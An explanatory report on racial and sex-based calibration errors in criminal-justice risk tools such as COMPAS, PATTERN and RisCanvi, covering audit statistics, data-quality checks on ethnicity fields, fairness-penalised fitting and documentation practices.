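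The bottom row of the table, which has had less attention, shows that among people with low scores, Black defendants reoffended more often than White defendants. This suggests that COMPAS underestimated their risk relative to the records. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested this by following people over time. Among those rated low risk, police rearrested Black defendants sooner and more often than White defendants, even when the study compared people with the same score out of ten. It found no such difference among people with medium or high scores. The calibration error is therefore in the opposite direction from the usual account of COMPAS, at least if arrests measure reoffending equally well in both groups.

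The case provides good evidence about base rates but very little about group size. The file covers people whom COMPAS scored, not the people whose records Northpointe used to build it. The company had published a validation study by 2009, years before these arrests. The smallest groups in the file are also too small to audit. ProPublica estimated how race affected the odds of a higher score after allowing for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. With only 11 Native American defendants, the estimate for that group is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds than those of White defendants to odds 18 times as high.

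### Hispanic defendants and women

There were enough Hispanic defendants to study, but most of the dispute over COMPAS did not cover them. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor, analyzed the same county's data in *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) and concluded that COMPAS overestimated reoffending among Hispanic defendants compared with White defendants.

ProPublica's published figures give only weak support to Hamilton's finding that the tool overestimates risk for Hispanic defendants. In ProPublica's model of time to reoffending, Hispanic defendants with high scores reoffended at about 0.83 times the rate of White defendants with high scores, but this difference is well within the margin of error. At low and medium scores the two groups were almost the same. ProPublica also found that Hispanic defendants were less likely to get a higher score than White defendants with similar records and outcomes,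 which is evidence against a large overestimate. Hamilton used several other tests, so the two sets of results need not conflict. But the evidence of bias against Hispanic defendants is less settled than the evidence of a gap between men and women.

Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years. After adjusting for age, criminal record and later reoffending, women were 19% more likely than men to get a higher score. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

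Women made up 19% of ProPublica's main sample. If COMPAS rated the same share of each sex high risk, a formula that gave everyone rated high risk the same probability of reoffending would put it at about 59%. That would be 11 points too high for women and less than 3 points too low for men, so the error would be larger for the smaller group.

### Sex and race as inputs

A developer can remove this error by giving the model a person's sex, because the formula can then assign different risks to a man and a woman with the same record. PATTERN, the tool US federal prisons use, has separate scoring scales for men and women, and its results suggest that this works. Of the people PATTERN rated low risk, 31% of men and 34% of women had a new arrest or went back to federal prison within three years. The figures for medium risk were 59% and 56%. Those for high risk were 78% and 70%, a smaller gap than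 the 14 points in COMPAS.

Race works the same way mathematically. The diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied ignored race, and it underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients, giving 1.9% to a type of White patient whose actual risk was 1.3%. As a result, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test that was likely to help them, and about 9% of White patients would have had one they didn't need. A model that included race made neither error. But a diabetes test measures the disease in the same way for everyone, whereas if arrests overstate one group's offending, a model that includes race will learn the overstatement.

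American courts review government classifications by race more strictly than classifications by sex. Under strict scrutiny, the test for race, the government must show that it has a compelling reason and no less drastic way of achieving its aim. In 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account, because this made the scores more accurate. The defendant had not argued that the practice violated equal protection, so the court did not decide that question. In 2017, in *Buck v. Davis*, the US Supreme Court ruled for a Black man on death row whose own lawyer had called an expert who linked his race to future violence.

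PATTERN's scoring guide has no item for race, so developers who want calibrated scores for each ethnic group have to get them in other ways.

### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

The First Step Act of 2018 required federal prisons to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending, and the Justice Department to test the assessment every year. The assessment, called PATTERN, adds up points for up to 15 facts about a person. Its four scales predict any reoffending and violent reoffending, with separate scales for men and women. The scoring guide is in the newest review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

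A hypothetical 28-year-old man is in prison for a drug offence. He has five criminal history points under the federal sentencing guidelines, a high-school diploma, an untreated drug problem and one minor breach of prison rules from more than a year ago. On the men's general scale he gets 28 points for his age, 16 for his criminal history and 1 for the breach, and loses 2 for the diploma. His total of 43 puts him in the medium-risk range of 40 to 54. On the violence scale he scores 21, which is low.

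If he completes two courses, he loses 6 points on the general scale and drops to low risk. Turning 30 would take off 7 points even if he completed no courses. Among the men the institute could follow from a first to a last assessment, age accounted for about a third of the average fall in the general score.

Whether prisoners are rated low or medium risk affects their time credits. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both the general and violence scales over two assessments. Over two years, the extra five days add up to about four months. Credits allow an earlier move to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have their credits applied at all, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many prisoners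 convicted of violent, sexual or certain other offences can't earn credits whatever their score.

People with good risk scores don't always get the time they were promised. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits* (2026) found that the prisons had not applied all the earned time towards halfway houses and home confinement for 21,190 of the 29,934 people it reviewed.

### Accuracy in five ethnic groups

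The newest review of PATTERN covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Prisons began using the tool only in January 2020, so researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison files. This makes the test cleaner, because the scores could not have affected how long anyone in the sample stayed in prison. The outcome is a new arrest (excluding most traffic offences) or a return to federal prison within three years of release. A return can follow a breach of release conditions rather than a new crime.

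These are the results for men on the general scale, using each man's last assessment before release.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 24.5 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Rated medium or high risk | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% | 26% |
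| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |

PATTERN's AUC is highest for Asian men and lowest for Native American men, the two smallest groups. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals (0.83 to 0.89 and 0.70 to 0.76) do not overlap. Group size is a poor guide to AUC here, as it was in Wisconsin.

The spread of scores within each group is a better guide to AUC. People are easy to rank when their group contains many at very low risk and some at very high risk. A quarter of Asian men were at minimum risk, compared with 2% of Native American men, whose scores were close together. Apart from Asian men, the groups fall in the same order by AUC as by spread. A low AUC can therefore result from similarity among the people in a group rather than from a fault in the tool.

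Women's results follow a similar pattern with far fewer people. The AUC on their general scale is 0.78 for White and Black women, 0.76 for Hispanic women, 0.73 for Native American women and 0.86 for Asian women. But the sample has only 96 Asian women, 16 of whom reoffended, and the confidence interval for their AUC runs from 0.72 to almost 1. On the violence scale, only one Asian woman had a new arrest, so her score alone determines the group's AUC.

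### The same score, different rearrest rates

AUC can't show whether a score means the same thing in every group. The review's appendix gives the number of people at each risk level who reoffended, which allows a direct comparison between groups. These are the shares of men with a new arrest or return to prison.

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
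| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

Native American men at low risk reoffended as often as Black men at medium risk. Some of these rates are based on few people (only 34 Native American men were at minimum risk), and a group's scores may fall mostly near the top or bottom of a risk level. The institute avoids the second problem with a regression that compares people who have the same score. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's reoffending rate and that of White people of the same sex with the same score. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

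| | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |
| Men, violent | +4.9 | +1.3 | +1.4* | −2.1* |
| Women, any reoffending | −7.9 | −4.4 | +11.1 | −9.9* |
| Women, violent | +1.6 | +0.9* | +2.2* | −3.3* |

A negative figure means that PATTERN overpredicts the group's risk relative to White prisoners, and a positive figure means that it underpredicts that risk. On the general scales, PATTERN overpredicts risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners and underpredicts it for Native American prisoners.

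Using White prisoners as the baseline hides how these errors relate to group size. A rough calculation instead compares each group of men with the average for all men with the same score, weighting each group by its size. By this measure, White men reoffended about 3 points more often than average, Black men 3 points less often, Hispanic men 1 point less often, Asian men 6 points less often and Native American men 16 points more often. The two smallest groups have the largest errors, as theory predicts for a pooled formula that doesn't use group membership. Size alone didn't cause these errors, though, and more records of the same kind would not remove them.

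Judged by the reliability of its risk labels, PATTERN is a clearer case of bias against Black people than COMPAS. In Broward County, higher COMPAS scores were about as reliable for Black defendants as for White ones. In the federal data on PATTERN, 72% of White men rated medium or high risk reoffended, compared with 66% of Black men. This difference explains part of the gap in false positive rates, which were 41% for Black men and 19% for White men. If 72% of the Black men with those ratings had reoffended and the false negative rate had stayed the same, the false positive rate for Black men would have been 30% by Chouldechova's identity. About half of the 22-point gap would therefore remain even if the labels were equally reliable.

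The violence scale errs in the other direction for Black men, whose rate of new violent arrests was almost 5 percentage points higher than that of White men with the same score. Applying the same correction for race to both scales would therefore make one of them worse.

The general scale underpredicts risk for Native American men, but they don't benefit much from this because the extra credits require a low rating on both scales. The violence scale rated 73% of Native American men medium or high risk, compared with 35% of White men. Among Native American men who had no new violent arrest, two-thirds were rated medium or high risk on this scale.

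The review doesn't explain why the general scale underestimates this group's risk. The federal guidelines don't count tribal court convictions toward the criminal history score, which can add up to 40 points on the general scale. A man with several tribal convictions could therefore look like a first offender. If this is the cause, the remedy is a better measure of criminal history.

### What successive reviews found

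Before the prisons adopted PATTERN, its developers removed two items that they believed made racial disparities worse, according to the National Institute of Justice. The first official review, in January 2021, found errors in how the developers had coded and scored some of the items. Consultants rebuilt the tool as version 1.3, which is still in use, and found the same pattern of over- and underprediction in both the old and new versions.

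The reviews since then have tested version 1.3 on people released later. For Black women, overprediction grew from 6.9 points among those released in the year to September 2018 to 7.9 points among those released the following year. It also grew for Black men, but shrank for Hispanic men from about 6 points to just over 4. The institute says changing arrest rates may have contributed. They can't fully explain the overprediction, because the tool already overpredicted for Black women in the data used to develop it.

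In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the score that separates low from medium risk on both general scales. This let more people earn the extra credits and narrowed most of the racial gaps in who qualified. But the National Institute of Justice acknowledges in its *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) that a new threshold can't correct the scores themselves. Two men with the same score still have different chances of rearrest.

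The institute has also considered replacing rearrest with reconviction as the outcome. The prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on the necessary data in September 2023. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was too early to say whether they could collect the data.

GAO named the August 2024 review as the most recent. The next review, covering people released in the year to September 2020, would be the first to include prisoners whom staff had scored with PATTERN. Its results will be harder to interpret because the pandemic changed early releases and policing in 2020.

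The people who test PATTERN have also worked on it. The institute hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque for the annual reviews, and the institute's consultants rebuilt the tool. Hester and Labrecque, with Gwinn, also published *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), which they call the tool's first external validation. They report unwelcome results openly, and outsiders can use the appendix to check much of the arithmetic. However, no independent team has audited PATTERN as ProPublica audited COMPAS.

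### Building calibration into the fit

Developers usually fit a model for accuracy and check it for fairness afterwards. At a criminology conference in November 2025, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque presented *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, which does both at once. The computer chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × F.

The prediction error is twice the log loss summed over all rows. F measures miscalibration between groups. The researchers calculate it by fitting a flexible curve that relates the score to the chance of rearrest, then measuring how much the fit improves when Black and White prisoners have separate curves. If the two curves are the same, F is close to zero. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to bring the curves closer together. Race affects the choice of weights, but once the weights are fixed, staff can score prisoners without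 knowing their race.

Without constraints, the computer can produce perverse solutions. If one group has longer criminal records and PATTERN overpredicts its risk, an easy way to reduce F is to make a long record raise a person's score by less, or even lower it. Hester and colleagues therefore required that a more serious record always raise the score and that taking part in rehabilitation always lower it.

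They report that the penalty improved calibration within racial groups at a small cost in AUC.

| AUC | Overall | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| With penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The table doesn't specify the sex or the scale, though the figures for the three largest groups match the men's general scale in the official review. The two smallest groups are again at opposite ends, and neither lost any accuracy to two decimal places. Hispanic prisoners lost the most. An AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.78 means about one more wrongly ordered pair in every hundred. That is a small loss if the calibration errors of 4 to 13 points largely disappear, so an agency would most need to know how large the remaining errors are.

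Hester and colleagues add that forcing perfect calibration would leave a model that predicts the same average rearrest rate for everyone. But that model would be miscalibrated for these groups, since a single score of 45% would be 27 points too low for Native American men and 17 points too high for Asian men. The conflict between calibration and accuracy comes from keeping race out of the score. A model that used race could be calibrated in every group without losing accuracy, but it would face the legal obstacles described earlier.

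### Arrests as the yardstick

Every figure for COMPAS and PATTERN is calculated by treating a recorded arrest, charge or return to prison as the true outcome. How much this matters depends on the size of the error an audit finds.

Suppose that 50% of White men with a certain PATTERN score are rearrested, and that, given the audit's gap of 6.6 points, 43.4% of Black men with the same score are. If police catch 80% of White reoffenders and 90% of Black reoffenders within three years, the true reoffending rates are 62.5% and 48%. PATTERN then overpredicts Black men's risk by 14 points, about twice the audit's figure. If the detection rates are reversed, the true rates are 56% and 54%, and the overprediction nearly disappears.

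The underprediction for Native American men is harder to attribute to uneven enforcement, because cancelling it would take a much larger distortion than cancelling the gap for Black men. At the same score, the rate for Native American men would be 62.5%, so police would have to be 25% more likely to catch Native American reoffenders than White ones for the true rates to be equal. That is possible, and returns to prison for breaking release conditions could add to the difference.

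An audit of this kind can show how well a tool predicts arrest and court records, and whether the same score predicts them equally well for each group. It can also detect a model that applies the majority's patterns to a small group. Whether the tool overstates a group's offending is a separate question, and the answer could differ between PATTERN's general and violence scales, because arrests seem to track violent offences more closely than they track drug offences.

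### OGRS and OASys in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which predicts reoffending mainly from age, sex and criminal history. They also use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a longer assessment that covers more topics, including housing, work and drug use, and produces its own risk scores. The predicted outcome is proven reoffending, which requires a conviction or caution, not just an arrest.

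Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes people whom police arrest and courts then acquit. This difference could be important, given Lymperopoulou's finding that courts did not convict defendants from ethnic minorities more often than White British defendants. But a person must still come to the attention of the police before being convicted, so conviction data keep any imbalance in whom officers search and which offences they miss.

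The Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) tested all the statistical tools then in use. It checked whether they predicted the right rates of reoffending for groups of offenders and whether they separated people at high risk from those at low risk. The tool for sexual reoffending had become less accurate, though the ministry still considered it acceptable. The ministry's summary mentions no results by ethnicity.

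In a 2015 collection of OASys research, the ministry reported that the scores ranked White offenders more accurately than Asian, Black and Mixed offenders. The researchers then allowed for differences in the groups' risk profiles, which matters because, as with PATTERN, a group whose members have similar risks is harder to rank. After this adjustment, the scores still predicted non-violent reoffending less accurately for all the minority groups, and violence less accurately for Black and Mixed offenders. These results are about ranking, so they don't show whether the scores were too high or too low for any group. They also predate more than a decade of changes in policing and in the tools.

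Outside researchers can't easily update the evidence on OASys. Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike, writing in The Conversation in 2023, called the tool a black box and objected that the ministry evaluates it internally while independent researchers lack access to the data needed to test it. Publishing how many people in each ethnic group reoffended at each risk level, as PATTERN's appendix does, would address part of that objection without identifying anyone.

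## Checks and reports before a model is used

Reoffending rates by ethnic group are useful only if the records classify people correctly, so a developer should first test the ethnicity field. Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, linked court records from ten states, including Wisconsin, to census and Social Security records. Most of the race and ethnicity data in the census and Social Security records came from the people themselves or their relatives. The court's label differed from the linked record for 17% of about 1.5 million defendants, and most of the errors involved groups other than White and Black people.

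| Group in the linked records | Court recorded the same group | Court recorded White | Court recorded Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | – | 2% |
| Black | 97% | 3% | – |
| Hispanic | 16% | 69% | 10% |
| Native American | 38% | 44% | 14% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28% | 46% | 16% |

A developer who checked only the defendants marked Hispanic would miss this, because 94% of those labels were right. The errors are among the defendants marked White, about 16% of whom were Hispanic in the linked records. Suppose a tool's scores are 12 points too low for Hispanic defendants and correct for everyone else. An audit of defendants marked White would find an average error of only 2 points, and an audit of those marked Hispanic would cover only a sixth of the defendants whose scores were too low.

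Finlay and colleagues interviewed records staff about why the errors persist. An officer usually enters the suspect's race in the incident report, and the jail, prosecutor and court copy it. Court staff don't use the field and would have to file formal paperwork to correct it. Prosecutors may also fear that a defence lawyer will use a correction to argue that police identified the wrong person. Prisons take more care because they consider gang affiliation when they assign housing, and they recorded 67% of Hispanic prisoners correctly. Taking the label from prison records would therefore remove many errors, but only for people who went to prison.

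The linked records are not a perfect standard either. Some people change how they describe themselves, and the researchers could not link many undocumented immigrants, who are disproportionately Hispanic. Mistaken links between different people probably explain little of the disagreement, since the two sources agreed on sex for at least 98% of people.

An agency that holds names can run an easier test by checking surnames against the group recorded for each person. ProPublica looked at traffic tickets that sheriff's deputies in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, issued over nearly six years. The deputies marked none of the 167 drivers named Lopez as Hispanic, and none of the 898 named Rodriguez, Martinez, Hernandez or Garcia. A surname is weak evidence about one driver, but finding no one marked as Hispanic among more than a thousand such drivers shows that the field is useless for this group.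 Outside researchers often can't repeat the test, because public files such as the Wisconsin one leave out names.

### Missing codes

Some agencies have no ethnicity field to test. *Why Are Jails Still Failing to Accurately Track Race and Ethnicity?* (Rodriguez, 2021) cites research that found that 40 US states report race in arrest records but only 15 report ethnicity. Where the field exists, staff may leave it empty. *Missing data and disproportionality*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, reports that ethnicity was unknown for 37% of the young adults prosecuted for more serious offences in England and Wales in 2024, compared with 7% in 2010.

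Black people made up 7% of all these young adults in 2024, but 11% of those whose ethnicity was known. The true share could be anywhere from 7% to 44%, depending on how many of the people with unknown ethnicity were Black. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies concludes that it is hard to tell whether overrepresentation has grown since 2010. Black people's share of those with a known ethnicity was about 2.2 times their share of young adult residents in both 2010 and 2024, because their share of residents also rose, from 4% to 5%. This suggests that overrepresentation changed little, provided the people with unknown ethnicity resemble the rest.

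A developer can partly test whether people with a recorded ethnicity resemble those without one by comparing the two groups' reoffending rates. If officers fill in the field more often for people they arrest repeatedly, the known members of an ethnic group will reoffend more than the group as a whole. Deleting the incomplete rows would hide this. It is better to keep "unknown" as a separate category in every table and report its size by year and agency, since one police force that stops recording ethnicity can change the national figures.

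### Counting groups and their combinations

The next step is to count the people in each group and compare the groups' shares with those in a named population, normally the people the model will score. Counts for whole groups can hide combinations of groups with few people. The table below shows the makeup of a county file of 10,000 cases with the same mix of race and sex as the Wisconsin data that Ash and colleagues published.

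| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,164 | 1,369 | 6,533 |
| Black | 1,882 | 373 | 2,255 |
| Hispanic | 611 | 77 | 688 |
| Native American | 301 | 131 | 432 |
| Asian | 81 | 11 | 92 |

Suppose the developer wants at least 100 cases for any group whose results it reports. Asian defendants as a whole fall below this minimum. Hispanic defendants and women each meet it, but Hispanic women do not. Only about four of the 11 Asian women would have a new offence, which is too few for a useful estimate.

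With more characteristics, there are soon too many combinations to check by eye. Five races, two sexes, three age bands and three types of offence make 90 full combinations, and 288 if the search also includes broader groups such as "women of any age". In 2019 Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish published an efficient way to search them. The search starts with the broadest groups and adds one characteristic at a time. When a group falls below the minimum, the search skips the narrower groups inside it, because they can't have more records. This produces a short list of the broadest groups with too few records, which for the table are "Asian defendants" and "Hispanic women".

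The developer sets the minimum by judging how much uncertainty to accept. When a file has several rows per person, the minimum should apply to the number of people rather than cases, since ten cases against one man contain much less information than one case against each of ten men.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose summarising a dataset with three numbers, which they call a Data Bias Profile. A developer can calculate all three from the dataset, without an outside source of correct labels.

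The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the rows minus the disadvantaged group's share. For White and Black defendants in Wisconsin it is

(964,922 − 333,036) / (964,922 + 333,036) = 0.49.

Dividing by all 1,476,967 cases instead gives 0.43, so a report has to state which rows it counted. The number doesn't show how much data there is. A file with 149 White and 51 Black defendants has the same difference of 0.49 as the Wisconsin file, which has 333,036 cases with Black defendants and is large enough for almost any model. Black defendants' share of the cases is also almost four times their share of residents, but a positive value looks like a shortage of them. If Black people made up 6% of a two-group file, which is their share of Wisconsin's residents, the difference would be 0.88. Ceccon and colleagues suggest judging the number against the target population, and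 it has little meaning without that comparison.

Mistakes in the counts also make the formula's result wrong. For example, Ceccon and colleagues published reversed percentages for Broward County, which would give a difference of 0.20 instead of −0.20.

The separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It uses AUC, here the probability that a person who was not rearrested gets a safer score than one who was. The developer calculates it four times:

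1. for a group A member who was not rearrested and a group B member who was;
2. for a group B member who was not rearrested and a group A member who was;
3. for two members of A;
4. for two members of B.

The separation difference is the average of two differences, the step 1 AUC minus the step 2 AUC and the step 3 AUC minus the step 4 AUC. In the example of 100 defendants near the start of the report, the four AUCs are 0.85, 0.52, 0.69 and 0.68, so the separation difference is 0.17. This positive value comes from the difference in base rates. The scores in the example are perfectly calibrated, and the result would be the same if every recorded outcome were correct. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

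The measure can also miss errors. When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately changed the labels of Black defendants in the Broward County file, the measure hardly rose. It is therefore a poor test for the kind of data that matters most here, and a low value should not reassure a court. Comparing arrests with surveys of victims and offenders is still the better check.

The last number in the profile is proxy strength, the AUC for predicting group membership from the other inputs. It was 0.69 for Broward County. Proxy strength is the most useful part of the profile for choosing a remedy because it indicates whether errors in one group's labels will stay within that group or spread to others. The profile has no thresholds for its numbers and compares only two groups at a time.

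### How precise is each group's result?

To test calibration, the developer takes people whose records were not used to fit the model, sorts them into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share who reoffended. This is done separately for every group. All of a person's cases should be in the same set, either training or test. Ash and colleagues supply a split of the Wisconsin file that keeps each person's cases together, along with a fully random split.

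Each share needs an interval. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If 40 of 100 people in a score band reoffend, the 95% confidence interval for the reoffending rate is about 40% ± 10 points. If 4,000 of 10,000 reoffend, it is about 40% ± 1 point. These intervals use the normal approximation, which is unreliable for very small groups or rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is better in those cases. If 4 of 34 people reoffend, for example, the Wilson interval runs from 5% to 27%.

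Accuracy figures also need intervals. For the XGBoost model in Wisconsin, Ash and colleagues reported accuracy to within 0.2 points for White defendants, 0.8 points for Native American defendants and 1.1 points for Asian defendants, based on repeatedly splitting the file and retraining. The simple formula gives similar widths for the larger groups but about 1.5 points for Asian defendants, so the published interval for that group, already the widest of the three, may be slightly too narrow.

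A statistical test is also most likely to miss a real problem when a group is small. Suppose a tool gives a score of 40% to 10,000 members of a large group, 40% of whom reoffend, and to some members of a small group, whose true reoffending rate is 50%. The table shows how often a standard test would detect this 10-point difference.

| Small group's members in the band | Interval around 50% | Chance of detecting the difference |
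|---|---|---|
| 20 | ± 22 points | 15% |
| 50 | ± 14 points | 29% |
| 200 | ± 7 points | 80% |
| 400 | ± 5 points | 98% |

If a county's test data include 200 Asian adults spread evenly over ten score bands, each band has 20. With so few people, a significance test would miss a 10-point error about six times in seven and find "no significant difference." A larger comparison group hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group.

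A developer can avoid the mistake by deciding beforehand how large an error would matter, say 5 points, and declaring a group well calibrated only if the whole interval lies within that limit. If the interval is wider, the result is inconclusive. Combining score bands or several years of data narrows the interval. Running many tests can lead to the opposite mistake. Testing five groups in ten bands means 50 tests, and two or three of them would look significant by chance even if the tool were perfect.

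### Calibration in overlapping groups

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for each group can still be miscalibrated for combinations of groups. In this invented example, a tool gives all 400 people a score of 40%.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, reoffended | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Black, reoffended | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
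| Both races, reoffended | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

The score is right for White people, Black people, men and women, but it is 10 points wrong for every combination of race and sex. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to be calibrated in every group on a list, however much the groups overlap. If S is the score and y the outcome, then for every group g on the list and every score v,

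|average of y among members of g with S = v, minus v| ≤ α,

where α is the error the developer will tolerate. To achieve this, the computer looks for a group and score where the error is larger than α, moves those people's scores to the observed rate, and repeats the search. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must end.

The list has to include the right groups. The example passes the check unchanged if the list contains only the two races and the two sexes, but the computer corrects the scores for all four combinations of race and sex if those are listed. A longer list finds more errors but leaves fewer people in each group, so some corrections will reflect chance. The method also adjusts a person's score according to the groups they belong to, which raises the legal difficulties of using race as an input.

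*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proposes a simpler correction and tests it on COMPAS. The method divides each defendant's score, from 1 to 10, by ten to get a predicted probability, then uses ordinary linear regression to find five adjustments, one each for Black, White, Hispanic, male and female defendants. A Black woman's new score is the old one plus the adjustments for Black and for female defendants. In the sample used to fit the adjustments, this makes the average error exactly zero in all five groups. Angelopoulos used 1,000 people from a file of 6,787, repeated the test on 100 random samples, and reports that the correction effectively removed the bias from every group.

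This property is weaker than multicalibration because it concerns only a group's average error over all scores. A tool could satisfy it and still overstate the risk of a group's low scorers and understate that of its high scorers. In the table above, the average error is already zero for both races and both sexes, so the method would not change the scores.

Angelopoulos also proves a limit on the bias that remains for new people. The limit is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is ten times looser for a group with 1% of the people than for one with 10%. It holds on average over many possible samples, but an agency has only one. If that sample includes ten members of a group, chance alone could shift the group's adjustment by about 15 points. The COMPAS test left out the rarest groups, so it provides no evidence about them.

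The proof also requires that membership in any group can't be worked out from membership in the others. The COMPAS test doesn't meet this condition, because everyone who is not male is female and everyone who is neither Black nor White is Hispanic. Dropping one of the five adjustments would fix this without changing anyone's corrected score.

Both methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so neither corrects label bias.

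### Equally accurate models that disagree

Group averages can't show whether a person's score depends on an arbitrary choice by the developer. Equally accurate models may label the same person differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured this for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The tool predicts whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release.

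They built a file of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as the current tool was built on. They then used a computer to search for simple points-based formulas with an error within one percentage point of the best one found and similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search found 78 formulas, which often assigned very different points to the same fact.

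All 78 formulas gave the same label to nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two formulas picked at random agreed on the label for 91% of people, on average. This is much higher than the minimum possible: among 78 models that each mislabel 35% of people, average agreement could be as low as 54%. But for the other 30% or so of people released, more than 500 in all, the label depended on which formula the prison happened to choose. Most of them had scores near the threshold.

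Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest score any of the 78 formulas produces, on the principle that prisoners should get the benefit of the doubt. The next table compares this rule with formulas chosen for accuracy alone and with the tool in use.

| 2019 releases | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 72% | 5% | 84% |
| Formulas chosen for accuracy | 65% | 43% | 17% |
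| Lowest of 78 scores | 71% | 28% | 31% |

The rule improves accuracy partly because the new formulas produce so many false alarms. The formulas chosen for accuracy labelled about 55% of people as likely to return to prison, although only 29% did, so a rule that can only lower scores could correct many of these errors. It would help less with a tool whose scores were already at the right level. The rule also misses more people who reoffend than the formulas chosen for accuracy do, though far fewer than RisCanvi.

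The study did not compare ethnic groups. A developer could compare them by refitting a model on many random samples of the training data and reporting the share of people in each group whose predicted label changes. This share may well be higher in a small group, because the model's predictions for that group are based on fewer records.

### Datasheets and model cards

The results of these checks need to reach whoever decides whether to use the model. A datasheet explains why someone made a dataset, what each row represents, how they collected and cleaned the information, and what people should not use the dataset for. A model card describes a fitted model, including its intended use, test data and results for each group.

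Ash and colleagues completed a datasheet for the Wisconsin file. The first six rows below condense entries from the datasheet and the accompanying paper. The last four show what a model card for their XGBoost model could contain.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rows | 1,476,967 cases ending in conviction, 2000 to 2018. One person can have several. |
| Left out | Dismissed cases, sealed records and defendants with no recorded race or sex |
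| Race | "Subjective information generally provided by the agency that filed the case" |
| Outcome | New offence in Wisconsin court records within two years; missing for 8% of cases |
| Known errors | Counts of previous offences are probably too low, especially in older cases |
| Permitted use | Academic research only |
| Accuracy | White 66.5% ± 0.2, Native American 63.0% ± 0.8, Asian 67.6% ± 1.1 |
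| False positive rate | From 20.2% ± 0.7 (Hispanic) to 32.7% ± 1.5 (Native American) |
| Calibration by group | Not tested |
| Unsuitable use | Decisions about real defendants |

Entries such as "not tested" are among the most valuable, because a court can use them to decide what to ask for. The documentation for the Wisconsin file includes another important entry, about its column for violent reoffending. That column would appeal to a developer who wanted an outcome less open to label bias. Ash and colleagues created it by using the language model GPT-4 to sort about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and non-violent. They had no correct answers to check the results against, and they noticed that the model sometimes classified the same description differently on a second run. Anyone who trains a model on that column should first have experts check a sample.

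In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but the sections on limitations and evaluation, where results by group would appear, were among those they most often left empty. The study covers models of all kinds, so the figures for criminal justice tools could be better or worse.

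A complete card doesn't ensure that people follow it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors in Catalonia opposed prisoners' release by quoting a high RisCanvi score that prison staff had already reviewed and lowered.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of these checks mandatory. Its high-risk category includes tools that help law enforcement authorities assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending. For these systems, Article 10 requires developers to document where the data came from and what they assume it measures, look for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

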